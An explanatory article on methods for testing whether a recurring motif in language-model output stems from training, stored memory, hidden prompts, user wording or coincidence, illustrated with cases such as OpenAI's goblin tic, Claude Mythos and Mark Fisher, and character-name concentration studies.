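# How researchers test whether a recurring motif in language model output comes from the model or from its context

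## What can make a phrase recur in a model's output

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Grok from xAI are chat products that use such models. Heavy users often notice the same names, images or turns of phrase recurring in unrelated conversations. A *motif* is a name, word, image, metaphor or theme that recurs across outputs more often than a stated baseline. The *baseline rate* is how often it would appear anyway, for example in human writing or in a control condition.

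A motif that comes from training may look the same to an observer as one that comes from a note in a user's account, but the source matters. A habit learned in training reaches every user and only the developer can remove it, while a note affects only the user whose account it is in, and that user can delete it.

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant for a bedtime story, a retirement poem, a name for a café, some advice about grief and a description of an imaginary town, each in a separate chat. The word "lantern" appears in all five answers.

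### Weights, context and chance

A model's next token (a word or part of a word) depends on its weights, its context and a random draw. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers inside the network, often many billions of them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Post-training then uses example answers, human preferences and rewards to shape the model into an assistant. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so there is no separate, neutral model beneath the assistant's manner. The developer freezes the weights after training, and ordinary chatting does not alter them.

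The context is all the text the model receives before it answers, and the user typically sees only part of it. It can include a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or operator. The context usually also includes a chat template, which consists of the role labels and default text that the software adds around each message.

From weights and context together the model computes a score z for every token that could come next. The software turns these scores into probabilities:

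pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

and then draws one token at random in proportion. T is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 "lantern" has a probability of 50 per cent, "candle" 30 and "torch" 20. At temperature 0.5 the same scores give 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 per cent, and close to zero the model writes "lantern" practically every time. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. A mild preference in the weights can therefore look like a fixation in a product with cautious settings, and Lin attributes much of the blandness of assistant prose to choices of this kind.

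### Two senses of "memory"

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as "memory-less functions" that take a prompt p and return an answer a, written f(p) → a. The model does not change between prompts. A chat feels continuous because the software resends the whole conversation with every new message. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers should do this, and they can include replies that Claude never wrote. The model has no separate record to check them against.

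A *session* is one conversation or one request. It starts without the text of earlier ones unless a product feature adds it. Such features are common. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, each request for text is "independent and stateless", but a developer can bring earlier text back into the context by attaching a saved conversation or the identifier of an earlier response. *Memory in ChatGPT*, which covers the consumer product, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the things that may shape an answer.

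"Memory" has two senses here that are easily confused. *Memorisation* is the reproduction of text learned in training and encoded in the weights. *Stored memory* means notes or summaries of earlier sessions that a product keeps in a database and inserts into later ones, so they reach the model only as context. Lin therefore rejects both popular accounts, that the assistant remembers everything about its user and that it remembers nothing.

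Text from a user's chats could influence the weights of a later model, because OpenAI may use personal chats to improve its models when the user leaves that setting on. But one user's mentions of lanterns would be a tiny share of the training text, so this is a weak explanation for a motif in that user's own chats.

### The rival explanations

The lantern may be a **tendency learned in training**. OpenAI documented such a tendency in its own models, which had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company traced the habit to a reward that was meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality but also scored creature metaphors highly. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The model could have picked up lanterns through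 a similar accident, or just because cosy scenes in the training text tend to contain them.

**Memorised text** would bring back the same sentence about a lantern, perhaps from a much-reprinted story, and not only the word. Models do reproduce famous passages and boilerplate, although Lin judges most outputs to be recombinations of patterns from many sources. The output alone does not always show whether a passage was memorised. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) found a DeepSeek model writing a mathematics question and its solution in a file format that labels one speaker as human and the other as GPT. The model might have memorised a training example or made up a convincing one.

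**Stored memory** can introduce the lantern from the user's earlier chats. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", his home town, which he had mentioned in other chats. Similarly, if the lantern user once discussed restoring an old ship's lamp, the system may now add a note about it to every request.

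**Hidden instructions** can make a phrase recur for all users at once. In May 2025 Grok answered questions about baseball and video games with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reported xAI's explanation that an employee had made an unauthorised change directing the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck had already suspected something similar, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. Her inference was reasonable but not conclusive, since memorised text would also come out nearly identical. The sudden onset across unrelated questions from many users is stronger evidence of an instruction.

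The lantern could also have come from the user's wording. Suppose all five requests ended with "keep it warm and gentle". That phrase would be **seeded wording**, meaning words in the context that make the same or related words more likely in the output. Reusing the prompt makes the problem worse, because five runs of one phrase are not five independent tests of the model. The chat template, which the user doesn't see, can have a similar effect. Kwon and Zou asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. With the usual template, the models mostly described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, they also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The narrower range could come from the template's words, the post-training that taught models how to respond to the template, or both.

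A **fault in shared servers** is a rarer cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a misconfiguration in August 2025 that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English prompts. A separate routing error tended to send a user's follow-up requests back to the same wrong server, which can make a fault seem specific to that user. Faults like the misconfiguration produce text that is out of place, so they are a poor explanation for a lantern that fits the bedtime story it appears in.

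The last possibility is **selective noticing**. Suppose "lantern" normally appears in 2 per cent of chats and a user has had 200. The expected number of chats containing it is four, and the chance of five or more is about 37 per cent. The user remembers the five chats with the word and forgets the other 195. The chance of some such coincidence is higher still, because "harbour" or "ember" would have seemed just as striking. OpenAI's investigation began when a few people noticed odd words, and the company then counted them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI also came across "frog" when it searched for further tics, but found most uses of it legitimate.

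Several of these causes can operate at once. Every output depends on both the weights and the context, so asking which of the two a motif comes from is slightly misleading. Researchers can more easily answer how much the motif's rate changes when they vary one and hold the other fixed.

### The four controls

*Clean initialisation* means starting each test with no earlier conversation, stored memory or user-specific instructions in the context, so that remembered conversations cannot affect the output. Opening a new chat is not enough. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that even a temporary chat can draw on memories unless the user selects the unpersonalised option before the first message. Users also cannot remove the operator's system prompt from a consumer product. To prevent interference from hidden prompts, Kwon and Zou worked only with models whose weights anyone can download.

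A fresh session removes earlier conversation but leaves the model's training unchanged. A motif that survives a properly clean start is therefore evidence of a tendency in the model, provided that the prompt did not suggest it and that it appears more often than its baseline rate. People often misread this result. For example, a user who keeps seeing lanterns on a brand-new account may conclude that the assistant still remembers earlier conversations.

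To test for seeded wording, researchers use *prompt neutralisation*, which removes or replaces wording that could suggest the motif. Kwon and Zou used an extreme version, in which the 36 prompts named no people, places or subjects, and some were just "Actually," or a punctuation mark. Across 256,000 samples from sixteen models, each model family still tended towards different subjects. Programming and mathematics made up over half the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models. Religious content made up 4.6 per cent of DeepSeek's output and less than 0.05 per cent of GPT-OSS's. There was no earlier chat that could explain these differences. But the prompts were not perfectly neutral, since openings in the style of an article produced more medicine and biology than the others did.

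*Time separation* repeats a test on different dates to see whether the motif persists. It is meant to detect temporary causes, such as a server fault or a short-lived instruction. Grok's South African digressions appeared to have stopped by the day after the change. But developers also replace models and edit system prompts, so a motif that disappears over a month may have come from either the model or the prompt.

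In *cross-system prompt variation*, researchers give differently worded prompts to models from different developers. This excludes causes confined to one company's product, including its stored memory, system prompt and servers. The researchers have to give every wording to every model. If each model gets a different question, the motif's absence from one model's output could be due to the model or to the question.

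Any of the four controls can have a *leak*, a path by which an influence it was meant to exclude still reaches the output. None of them accounts for selective noticing unless the researcher chooses the motif in advance and also counts the outputs that lack it.

### What the lantern user should expect

Suppose the user now tries all four, changing one thing at a time and running enough chats each time to estimate how often the phrase appears. The explanations predict different results.

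| If the cause is… | New account, no stored memory | Reworded question | A month's wait | Another developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency learned in training | Lanterns continue | Continue, perhaps at a different rate | Continue until the developer changes the model | Stop, unless the two models' training has something in common |
| Memorised text | Same sentence returns | Stops if the new wording no longer leads into the passage | Same sentence returns until the model changes | Returns if the passage is widely copied |
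| Stored memory | Lanterns stop | Continue | Continue until the notes change | Stop |
| Hidden system prompt | Continue | Continue | Stop if the operator edits the prompt | Stop |
| Wording or reuse of the prompt | Continue | Stop | Continue | Continue, if other models respond to the same cue |
| Server fault | Continue only if requests reach the faulty server | Continue | Stop after the repair | Stop |
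| Selective noticing | Fall to the baseline rate | Fall to the baseline rate | Fall to the baseline rate | Stay near that model's own baseline |

No single test identifies the cause. Switching to a new account distinguishes stored memory from most other causes, but a phrase that comes from a learned tendency or a hidden system prompt can recur even in a new account and after the user rewords the request. Someone who can only use the consumer product may never be able to tell those two causes apart. A researcher who can run the model without the operator's prompt has a much better chance.

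Lanterns in the output of a second company's model are also weaker evidence than they may seem. They would appear if both models were given the same cue in the question, if their training text overlapped, or if human writers already favoured lanterns for gentle scenes.

A learned tendency may need a trigger, so the rewording column can wrongly suggest that a motif comes only from the context. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. A tester who switched the personality off would have seen the goblins nearly disappear and could easily have blamed the instructions alone, even though rewards in training had been amplifying the habit.

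## Reports from individual conversations

Most evidence about recurring motifs comes from people who noticed one while using a model, as OpenAI's employees first did with goblins. Such a report can show that a motif appeared but rarely why, because people tend to save striking conversations rather than ordinary ones, and they seldom know everything that was in the context.

### Mark Fisher and Thomas Nagel

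Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's testing and behaviour, includes a section of staff impressions. Only a limited group of partners could use the model, so Anthropic added the section to give outsiders some idea of its character. The section reports that the model mentioned Mark Fisher, a British cultural theorist, in "several separate and unrelated" philosophy chats. When users asked to hear more about him, it gave replies like "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." The American philosopher Thomas Nagel also came up repeatedly.

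Anthropic does not state how many conversations "several" means, how many people held them, or how many other philosophy conversations did not mention Fisher. It also omits the prompts and any comparison rate, such as how often an earlier Claude model mentions him. The conversations may have been unrelated, but they were all about philosophy, so the relevant baseline is how often Fisher comes up in similar discussions. For example, he would be an obvious reference in a conversation about capitalism and popular culture.

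The line about hoping to be asked adds little evidence that the motif comes from the model, because Fisher's name was already in the context and the user had just shown interest in him. The model might have responded just as enthusiastically to a question about any other thinker it had mentioned.

Readers also can't assume that every exchange in this part of the card began from an empty context. Anthropic quotes a message in which a Slack bot running on the model attributes its knowledge of an earlier joke to reading "continuity notes." Nothing connects the bot to the Fisher conversations, but the example shows why a report should include the settings. Anecdotes can also be attributed to the wrong model. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from the same part of the card because it had come from Claude Opus 4.6.

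Anthropic describes these impressions as "illustrative" and warns that they depend on a particular context and conversation partner. It counted topics elsewhere in the card, across 200 conversations between copies of each model, but not here. Two weeks later Carrigan (2026), in *Claude Mythos is particularly fond of Mark Fisher and Thomas Nagel*, quoted the passage, which contains no explanation, and asked whether anyone had a plausible one.

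There is slightly more evidence on Nagel. Anthropic gave the model pairs of tasks and let it choose which to complete. In one example, it preferred designing an immersive art experience about an animal's sensory world to designing a cheap water filter, and it cited Nagel in its reasoning. But Nagel's best-known essay is "What is it like to be a bat?", so the task itself nearly supplied the reference.

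The other finding comes from the model's activations, the long list of numbers it uses to represent each token as it processes text. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to describe the activations at a single token in ordinary language, and calls this tool an activation verbalizer. The descriptions mentioned Nagel during discussions of consciousness and experience, which suggests that the model's association with him isn't limited to a few quotable replies.

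Anthropic cautions that verbalizers can invent details. It treats a concept as well supported when the descriptions mention it consistently, especially at several tokens, but it gives no count for Nagel. The verbalizer is also a version of the same model, so if that model tends to bring up Nagel whenever the subject is consciousness, the verbalizer might name him when the activations represent only consciousness. Activations depend on the context as well as the weights, so finding Nagel in them would not by itself show whether he came from the weights or the context.

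### Personal motifs that return without memory

Other reports claim, more surprisingly, that something personal to the user came back in a session with no access to earlier ones. In a post submitted to the forum LessWrong in May 2025, a user of GPT models says that emotionally significant sentences from earlier chats reappeared in new ones, even in incognito sessions without a login, and that nobody had typed them in again. The user also says that the models came up with a Korean name for the phenomenon, "Kyeol", and often used it unprompted.

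If the account is accurate in every detail, coincidence is a poor explanation. A distinctive ten-word sentence is very unlikely to recur word for word by chance, although a common word like "lantern" easily could. The user also considered more ordinary explanations, including hallucination, a side effect of training on emotional language, and similar outputs from repeated sampling.

The user's strongest case was a logged-out session in which the model wrote that it had "felt a resonance" from the earlier phrases. When the user asked whether it belonged to a lineage of GPT models, its output rejected that label but agreed that the words had reached it. The question itself introduced the idea of a lineage into the context, and a model can agree with a suggestion without any record of the events behind it. The deciding question is whether the model produced the old phrases before the user had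 hinted at them, which can only be settled by checking the full exchange.

In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *GPT Recalls Information from Previous Conversations with Memory Off*, a user reports asking ChatGPT about a personal hypothesis that it had earlier named "Kernel Theory". The user had switched memory off and opened a blank conversation, but ChatGPT still gave a detailed account of the theory. The user thought the account was far too detailed to have come from the name alone. That argument is reasonable, and other people could test it by asking the same question from their own accounts. If they got equally good descriptions, the name would have been enough.

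The user also asked the model where its answer had come from. It first replied that it had worked from the name, and later that the user's phrasing had acted as an instruction to recall past interactions. Neither reply is good evidence of the answer's source, because the model writes an explanation by continuing the conversation and has no log of what produced its previous answer. Such explanations can be right when the source is in the context, as when ChatGPT told Willison that it had added the Half Moon Bay sign partly because he had mentioned being there. A session that really has no memory contains no record of earlier conversations for the model to use.

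### The same person in every session

Even if these users had switched off every form of memory, they could still have carried context from one conversation to the next themselves. This is the main way context carries over in reports of recurrence without memory. A new account removes the old notes and a different product has different hidden instructions, but users bring the same vocabulary, interests and habits of argument to both. They also steer the conversation by pursuing replies that seem familiar and correcting those that do not.

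*The reflective threshold exploring novel emergent continuity* describes a 37-part interaction with ChatGPT in which a human deliberately acted as the model's external memory by reintroducing fragments of earlier conversations, along with symbols and philosophical phrasing. The model then behaved as if it remembered. People can also do this unintentionally, with much subtler cues.

*Reconstructive Persistence in Stateless Language Models*, a paper by an independent researcher, proposes that a sufficiently distinctive user can bring a fresh model back to the same rhetoric, symbols and apparent identity, even across accounts and model families. In this theory, the user's style and pattern of corrections recreate the earlier manner each time, perhaps within three or four turns, without the model remembering anything. If this is right, a user could see a real recurrence in an empty session and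 wrongly infer hidden memory.

The paper proposes to measure the effect by converting each response into a list of numbers z that summarises its style and content, and then calculating

M = d(z, A₋ᵤ) − d(z, Aᵤ)

Here d is a distance, Aᵤ represents the responses this user typically received, and A₋ᵤ is the nearest alternative, such as the responses another user receives. M is positive when the new response is closer to the user's own history.

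A positive M could still come from the topic or from a few giveaway words, so the plan compares nine kinds of prompt. One has the user's full manner, and others keep only the style, keep only the favourite concepts, scramble the sentence order or imitate someone else. Running fifty conversations for each kind of prompt with each of four model families gives 1,800 conversations. The style-only prompts matter most for a motif because they leave out the user's distinctive concepts. If the motif still appeared, the user's manner would be evoking it. If it appeared only when the prompt mentioned those concepts, the prompt's wording would be enough to explain it.

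The paper sets out results that would count against the theory. For example, if the user's full manner did no better than another user's, the researcher would reject the user-specific explanation. These are good tests, but the researcher has not yet run the planned trials. The archive of conversations that inspired the theory also remains private, so outsiders cannot yet check the paper's claim that the recurrence is "reproducible". The paper identifies the main danger in its own method, which is choosing similar examples to define the pattern and then treating their similarity as confirmation.

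There is better evidence for parts of the mechanism. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that models' style converges on that of their input. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examines both this and the reverse, in which people adopt the model's style. A user could then pick up a phrase in one chat and carry it into the next without noticing.

Models can also recognise some people from their prose. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft, and it named her as the most likely author. She had memory off and was using incognito mode, as she explains in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. A friend got the same result on his computer, and so did she through the API, which lets programs query the model directly. Stevens (2026), a much less prominent writer, describes a similar test in *Claude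 knows who you are*. He cleared his custom instructions and changed his account name to "Unknown Visitor", but Claude still identified him. When he asked in a separate chat what it knew about him, it claimed to know nothing, so asking that question is a poor way to test whether a session is anonymous.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested this on a much larger scale. Without web access or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55 per cent of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public. Accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing was in the model's pretraining data. A prolific writer's personal motif could therefore return because the weights already associate the writer's style with their published themes. This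 is an inference, since these tests measured whether the model could name the writer, not whether familiar themes came back unprompted. It also would not help explain the experience of someone who has published almost nothing, since Claude failed to identify Piper's friends who had little public writing.

Claude sometimes attributed a friend's words to Piper, though. A correct identification is therefore stronger evidence if the model rarely gives the same name for other people's writing. Leftover context can also hide a real tendency as well as create a false one. One of Piper's readers at first couldn't reproduce her result because Claude kept guessing writers listed in the reader's saved preferences, even in incognito mode. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

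To test whether a recurring motif comes from the user or the model, a second person would need to make the same request in their own words, without knowing which motif to look for. Piper's friend used a different computer and account but submitted her text, which was right for a test of authorship but would not separate her influence on a motif from the model's.

### Ten stories and a character called Eleanor

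The user's history matters less when anyone can send the same short prompt. In *The Eleanor Chen Effect* (2026), Substratia, a maker of memory tools for AI, describes asking fresh instances of Claude Sonnet for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". Of the ten stories, seven had a character called Eleanor or a variant, six used the surname Chen, and three were titled "The Algorithm of Absence".

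Chance does not explain how often the name recurs. Even if one story in ten normally contained an Eleanor, seven or more would contain one in only about one of every 110,000 sets of ten stories. But every story came from the same prompt, which set the genre, subject and mood. Eight stories featured a researcher or scientist and six a blinking cursor, which is unsurprising in fiction about AI. The name is more interesting because the prompt did not suggest it as directly.

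Still, ten answers to one prompt cannot show whether Claude favours Eleanor in fiction generally, or only for bereaved characters or AI researchers. Even for this prompt, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate at which Eleanor appears runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. Substratia suggests that small changes to a prompt could alter the result, and stories from several prompts would have been a better test of its claim about how Claude writes.

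Substratia also lists "AI names with vowels" as a pattern in all ten stories, though almost any name has vowels. Its other patterns are more specific, but this one shows how easily people can find meaningless similarities when they look for them after reading the outputs.

### How many coincidences to expect

Suppose a user would find any of 200 motifs striking, and each has a 1 per cent chance of recurring in that user's chats during a month. The expected number of recurring motifs is 200 × 0.01, or two. If the motifs are independent, the chance that at least one recurs is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If the user had named one motif beforehand, the chance of that motif recurring would be 1 per cent.

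Selective noticing makes the Fisher and Nagel report hard to judge. If Anthropic's staff would have remarked on any of 200 thinkers, and each had a 1 per cent chance of turning up repeatedly, they should have expected two to do so. Those figures are invented and the real chances could be much lower, but nobody can rule out coincidence without counts.

The problem grows when many people use the same product. Among a million users, a coincidence with a chance of one in 100,000 should happen to about ten. Those ten have good reason to be surprised and may post about it, while the others have nothing to report. If they all do, readers see what look like ten independent confirmations.

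The Eleanor result is harder to explain by selective noticing. Even if Substratia would have noticed any of 1,000 names, and each had the one-in-ten baseline assumed above, the chance of some name appearing in at least seven stories would be below 1 per cent. However, the test still cannot separate the model's general habits from its response to that prompt.

### Making a report testable

A testable report includes full transcripts, starting with the user's first message, because excerpts can leave out where the user introduced the motif. The report should also record the date, the model version, the product or API, the memory setting, any custom instructions, and the system prompt if the user can see it. It should cover every session, including those in which the motif never appeared.

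Before starting, the user should name the motif and decide what will count as a match. The lantern user from the earlier example could write down "lantern or lanterns, but not lamp" and then run 100 new chats. If the word normally appears in 2 per cent of such chats, about two should contain it, and the chance of seven or more is roughly 0.4 per cent, so seven would be good evidence of an unusual rate. To find out whether the user's phrasing was responsible, a friend who has not heard about the lanterns could write the requests for another 100 chats.

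## Repeated sampling from an empty context

A hundred chats run by an uninformed friend come close to a controlled experiment, but users of a consumer product cannot see its system prompt or check which version of the model is answering. Researchers usually avoid these problems by working through the API, where they control far more of the context and can send the same request hundreds of times.

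### Setting up the test

The first step in testing whether a model puts lanterns in bedtime stories unusually often is to fix the exact version of the model, because a name like "GPT-4" can cover several. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, also asks for the temperature, the other sampling settings and the date, since a provider can change how a model behaves without changing its name. Researchers who have only the web product cannot meet this standard, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that they state that the underlying version is unknown.

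Each story then needs its own call with no history. Some experiments deliberately keep the history. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which presents a software package for running psychology experiments on language models, describes a design in which the model receives its earlier trials along with each new one, much as a human participant would remember them. This design would make a lantern count unreliable. If the first story happened to include a lantern, the word would be in the context for the second, and a hundred stories could include lanterns because the first one did by chance.

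The researcher also writes the system prompt, or deliberately leaves it empty, and records it word for word. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, added no system prompt but kept each provider's default settings, so the differences they found between models include any caused by those defaults. The chat template normally stays in place too.

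The researcher next sets a counting rule. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a template in which researchers write down, before the test, the exact quantity they will calculate, what makes an output valid and what they will do with invalid ones. For the lantern test, the quantity could be the share of complete stories that contain "lantern" or "lanterns". If the model refused, the researcher might retry once and drop the case if it refused again.

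These choices can decide the result. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. The versions differed in model, system prompt, question and treatment of outliers, among other things, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher who chose a version after seeing the results could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. Each extra attempt takes seconds and costs pennies, and readers never learn about the unreported ones. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried first.

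A motif needs to be tested on new outputs, because the outputs that suggested it cannot also confirm it. Substratia's ten stories were a good reason to generate a new batch and count Eleanors, but the original ten should be left out of the count. Thomas and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which researchers commit to a procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In their own trial, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on the new model. This works well when researchers use the model as a measuring instrument. It suits motifs less well, because if Eleanor disappeared in the next model, the original finding could have been a fluke or the habit could have been specific to the earlier version. Taking new samples from the same version is a more direct check.

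Identifying a theme takes judgement, unlike counting a word. A coder might have to decide, for example, whether a streetlamp in fog counts as "light in darkness". The coder should not know which prompt or model produced each story, so the researcher shuffles the outputs and removes the labels. If the coder is another language model, the researcher also needs to fix its version and instructions in advance. Thomas and colleagues gave models peer reviews from 2020, which they presumed people had written, and found that some combinations of model and instructions labelled 3 per cent or more of them as AI-generated.

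Finally, the test needs a baseline, which depends on the claim. To test whether models overuse lanterns, researchers need to compare their output with human bedtime stories, but to test whether a particular prompt encourages lanterns, they need to compare it with the same model's output from another prompt. Repeating the test should produce a similar rate, not the same stories. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) suggests agreeing beforehand on how close the result must be, for example within two standard deviations of the original average.

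### Elara, Elias and Tiber

Character names suit this kind of test because they are easy to count and the plot rarely requires a particular one. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. For most of the stories, the prompt supplied five pictograms, either as an image or as a list of words, and the model had to include them all in order. Another model extracted the characters and found 57,878 with proper names. The researchers excluded characters known only by a role, such as "the detective", and names taken directly from the pictograms.

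The 20 models are versions of ten systems, several of which appear more than once as text, image or reasoning models. Results from two versions of Gemma are less independent than results from Gemma and Llama, so significance tests that treat all 20 as independent probably overstate the certainty. However, the ranking of the methods described below stayed almost the same whichever model family the researchers left out.

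To measure repetition they used what they call the Slop Ratio:

SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of named characters, and cᵢ is the number with name i. There are N(N − 1) ways to pick one character and then a different one, and both characters have name i in cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) of them. SR is therefore the chance that two characters drawn at random share a name. If one name occurs 30 times among 100 characters and the other 70 names are all different, SR is 30 × 29 / (100 × 99) = 870/9,900, or 8.8 per cent. If three names occurred ten times each and the other 70 were still all different, SR would be 2.7 per cent, so the measure is especially sensitive to a single dominant name.

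SR also reduces selective noticing because it treats all names alike. Nobody has to single out Elara as suspicious, either before or after reading the stories.

When the models chose character names freely, SR averaged 7.3 per cent, excluding Llama 3.3 70B, which used proper names in only 12 per cent of its stories. SR was highest for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, at 18.8 per cent, and that model's most common name was Elias. Across the English stories, Elara accounted for 18.0 per cent of named characters and Tiber for 12.3 per cent, although only versions of Gemma used Tiber.

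For comparison, the most popular name in the 2008 US birth records, Jacob, had a share of 0.7 per cent, and none of the five leading names in the English stories was among the 100 most popular names in those records. Stories that people wrote from the same pictograms would have been a better baseline than the names parents give babies. People would be very unlikely to call nearly a fifth of their characters Elara, but we can't tell from the birth records how much lower the human rate would be.

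### Banning the favourites

The researchers then tried to reduce the repetition. In one method, they gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them. In another, a reviewing system looked up each name in a database and triggered a rewrite if the name had appeared too often.

In a method called speculative naming, the model writes a story with placeholders for the characters and then proposes five sets of names, each with a stated probability. In the strict version, the software picks the most probable set in which every name belongs to fewer than 2 per cent of characters, both in the model's original stories and in the current run. If no set qualifies, it picks the least repetitive one.

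To find out whether repetition had disappeared or only moved to other names, they split SR into two parts. The first covers familiar names, those that made up at least 2 per cent of a model's characters before any intervention. The second covers all other names.

| Method | SR from familiar names | SR from other names | Average share of the most common name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | 0.2% | 20.9% |
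| List of 20 banned names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Reviewing system | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| Speculative naming, strict version | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.6% |

With the banned list, Gemma stopped using Tiber and named 44 characters Hemlock. Ministral replaced Elias with Veyra, which it used 42 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compare this to squeezing a balloon and write that the new names "concentrate just as heavily", but their averages show a weaker effect. The banned list increased repetition among other names about sevenfold, but total SR still fell from over 7 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, so most of the concentration disappeared and a smaller part moved to other names.

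Llama was an exception, with its SR rising from 2.8 to 8.1 per cent. The list seems to have prompted it to name characters it would otherwise have left nameless, and it called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. The list also made names less realistic across the models. In English, the share of characters with a first name found in US records fell from 52 to 20 per cent, and the equivalent share in German from 43 to 9 per cent.

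A researcher who had counted only the name Elara would have concluded that the ban eliminated the motif. Whether that conclusion is correct depends on how the researcher defines the motif, because a model can stop using one name and still reuse other names too often.

Speculative naming reduced average SR from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent. The strict version is designed to reject familiar names, so the zero for those names is unsurprising. More informatively, a version with no rejection rule still reduced average SR to 0.8 per cent. It only had the model write placeholders and then propose several sets of names with probabilities, which the software used to choose a set. The weights had not changed, so the models could already produce much more varied names, and the repetition depended heavily on how the prompt asked for them.

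The counting rule mattered here too, because the main analysis treats "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as different names. Speculative naming produced about 40 per cent two-part names, compared with 3 to 5 per cent without intervention. When the researchers counted first names only, SR under the strict version rose from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent, barely better than the reviewing system's 1.1. Some of speculative naming's apparent advantage therefore came from adding surnames.

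The study also included a small blind comparison in which three readers, one of them the first author, judged 44 pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each. They found the names from strict speculative naming more natural than the originals in six of the eight comparisons that had a winner, and another four were ties. Six out of eight could easily be chance (p = 0.29), so the result suggests that the new names were not obviously worse, but it is weaker evidence that they were better. The readers also checked three stories in which the extracting model had flagged a name as coming from the pictograms, and two readers each confirmed only one. Three stories are too few to estimate an error rate, but errors matter because these flags determine which names enter SR.

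The stories and code are public, so other researchers can redo the counts. Repeating the experiment exactly would be harder, because the paper gives neither the sampling temperature nor a system prompt. Each combination of model and method was also run only once, for about 200 stories, so the results don't show how much identical runs would differ.

### An anti-cliché instruction

The researchers also tried a general instruction to avoid clichéd names. In one subset of the data, which they do not identify, this instruction raised concentration in the opening words of sentences, such as "in the heart of", from 32.5 to 53.8 per cent. These figures do not cover character names. The subset is presumably narrower than a model's whole output, because the researchers report elsewhere that the most common story opening reached at most 22 per cent for any model. This is a single extreme case out of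 many, so it is weak evidence that such instructions generally backfire.

For names, the instruction raised SR by an average of 1.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.6). SR got worse in 13 of the 20 models, but 20 coin tosses give 13 or more heads about 13 per cent of the time. The instruction clearly didn't help, but the study doesn't establish that it made names more repetitive.

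Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest that mentioning what to avoid may make it more likely. If so, their banned list should have made the problem worse, because it put the actual names in the context, but the models mostly stopped using them.

### None in fifty

Now suppose the researcher generates 50 bedtime stories and none contains a lantern. It would be wrong to conclude that the model never writes about lanterns. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent stories is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce an empty sample 5 per cent of the time satisfies

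(1 − r)⁵⁰ = 0.05

which gives r = 5.8 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the researcher can say only that the rate is below about 6 per cent.

If a motif appears in none of n samples, and n is larger than about 30, the upper limit on its true rate at 95 per cent confidence is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this well-known shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might wrongly treat the risk as zero. The upper limit is smaller at 90 per cent confidence. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, uses 2.303/n for that level, which gives 4.6 per cent for 50 stories.

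By the same rule, the researcher would need about 300 stories without a lantern to rule out a rate of 1 per cent. Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. If lanterns appeared in five of 50 stories from one prompt and none of 50 from another, the two prompts could still have the same underlying rate. With equal rates, all five lantern stories would come from the same prompt about 6 per cent of the time.

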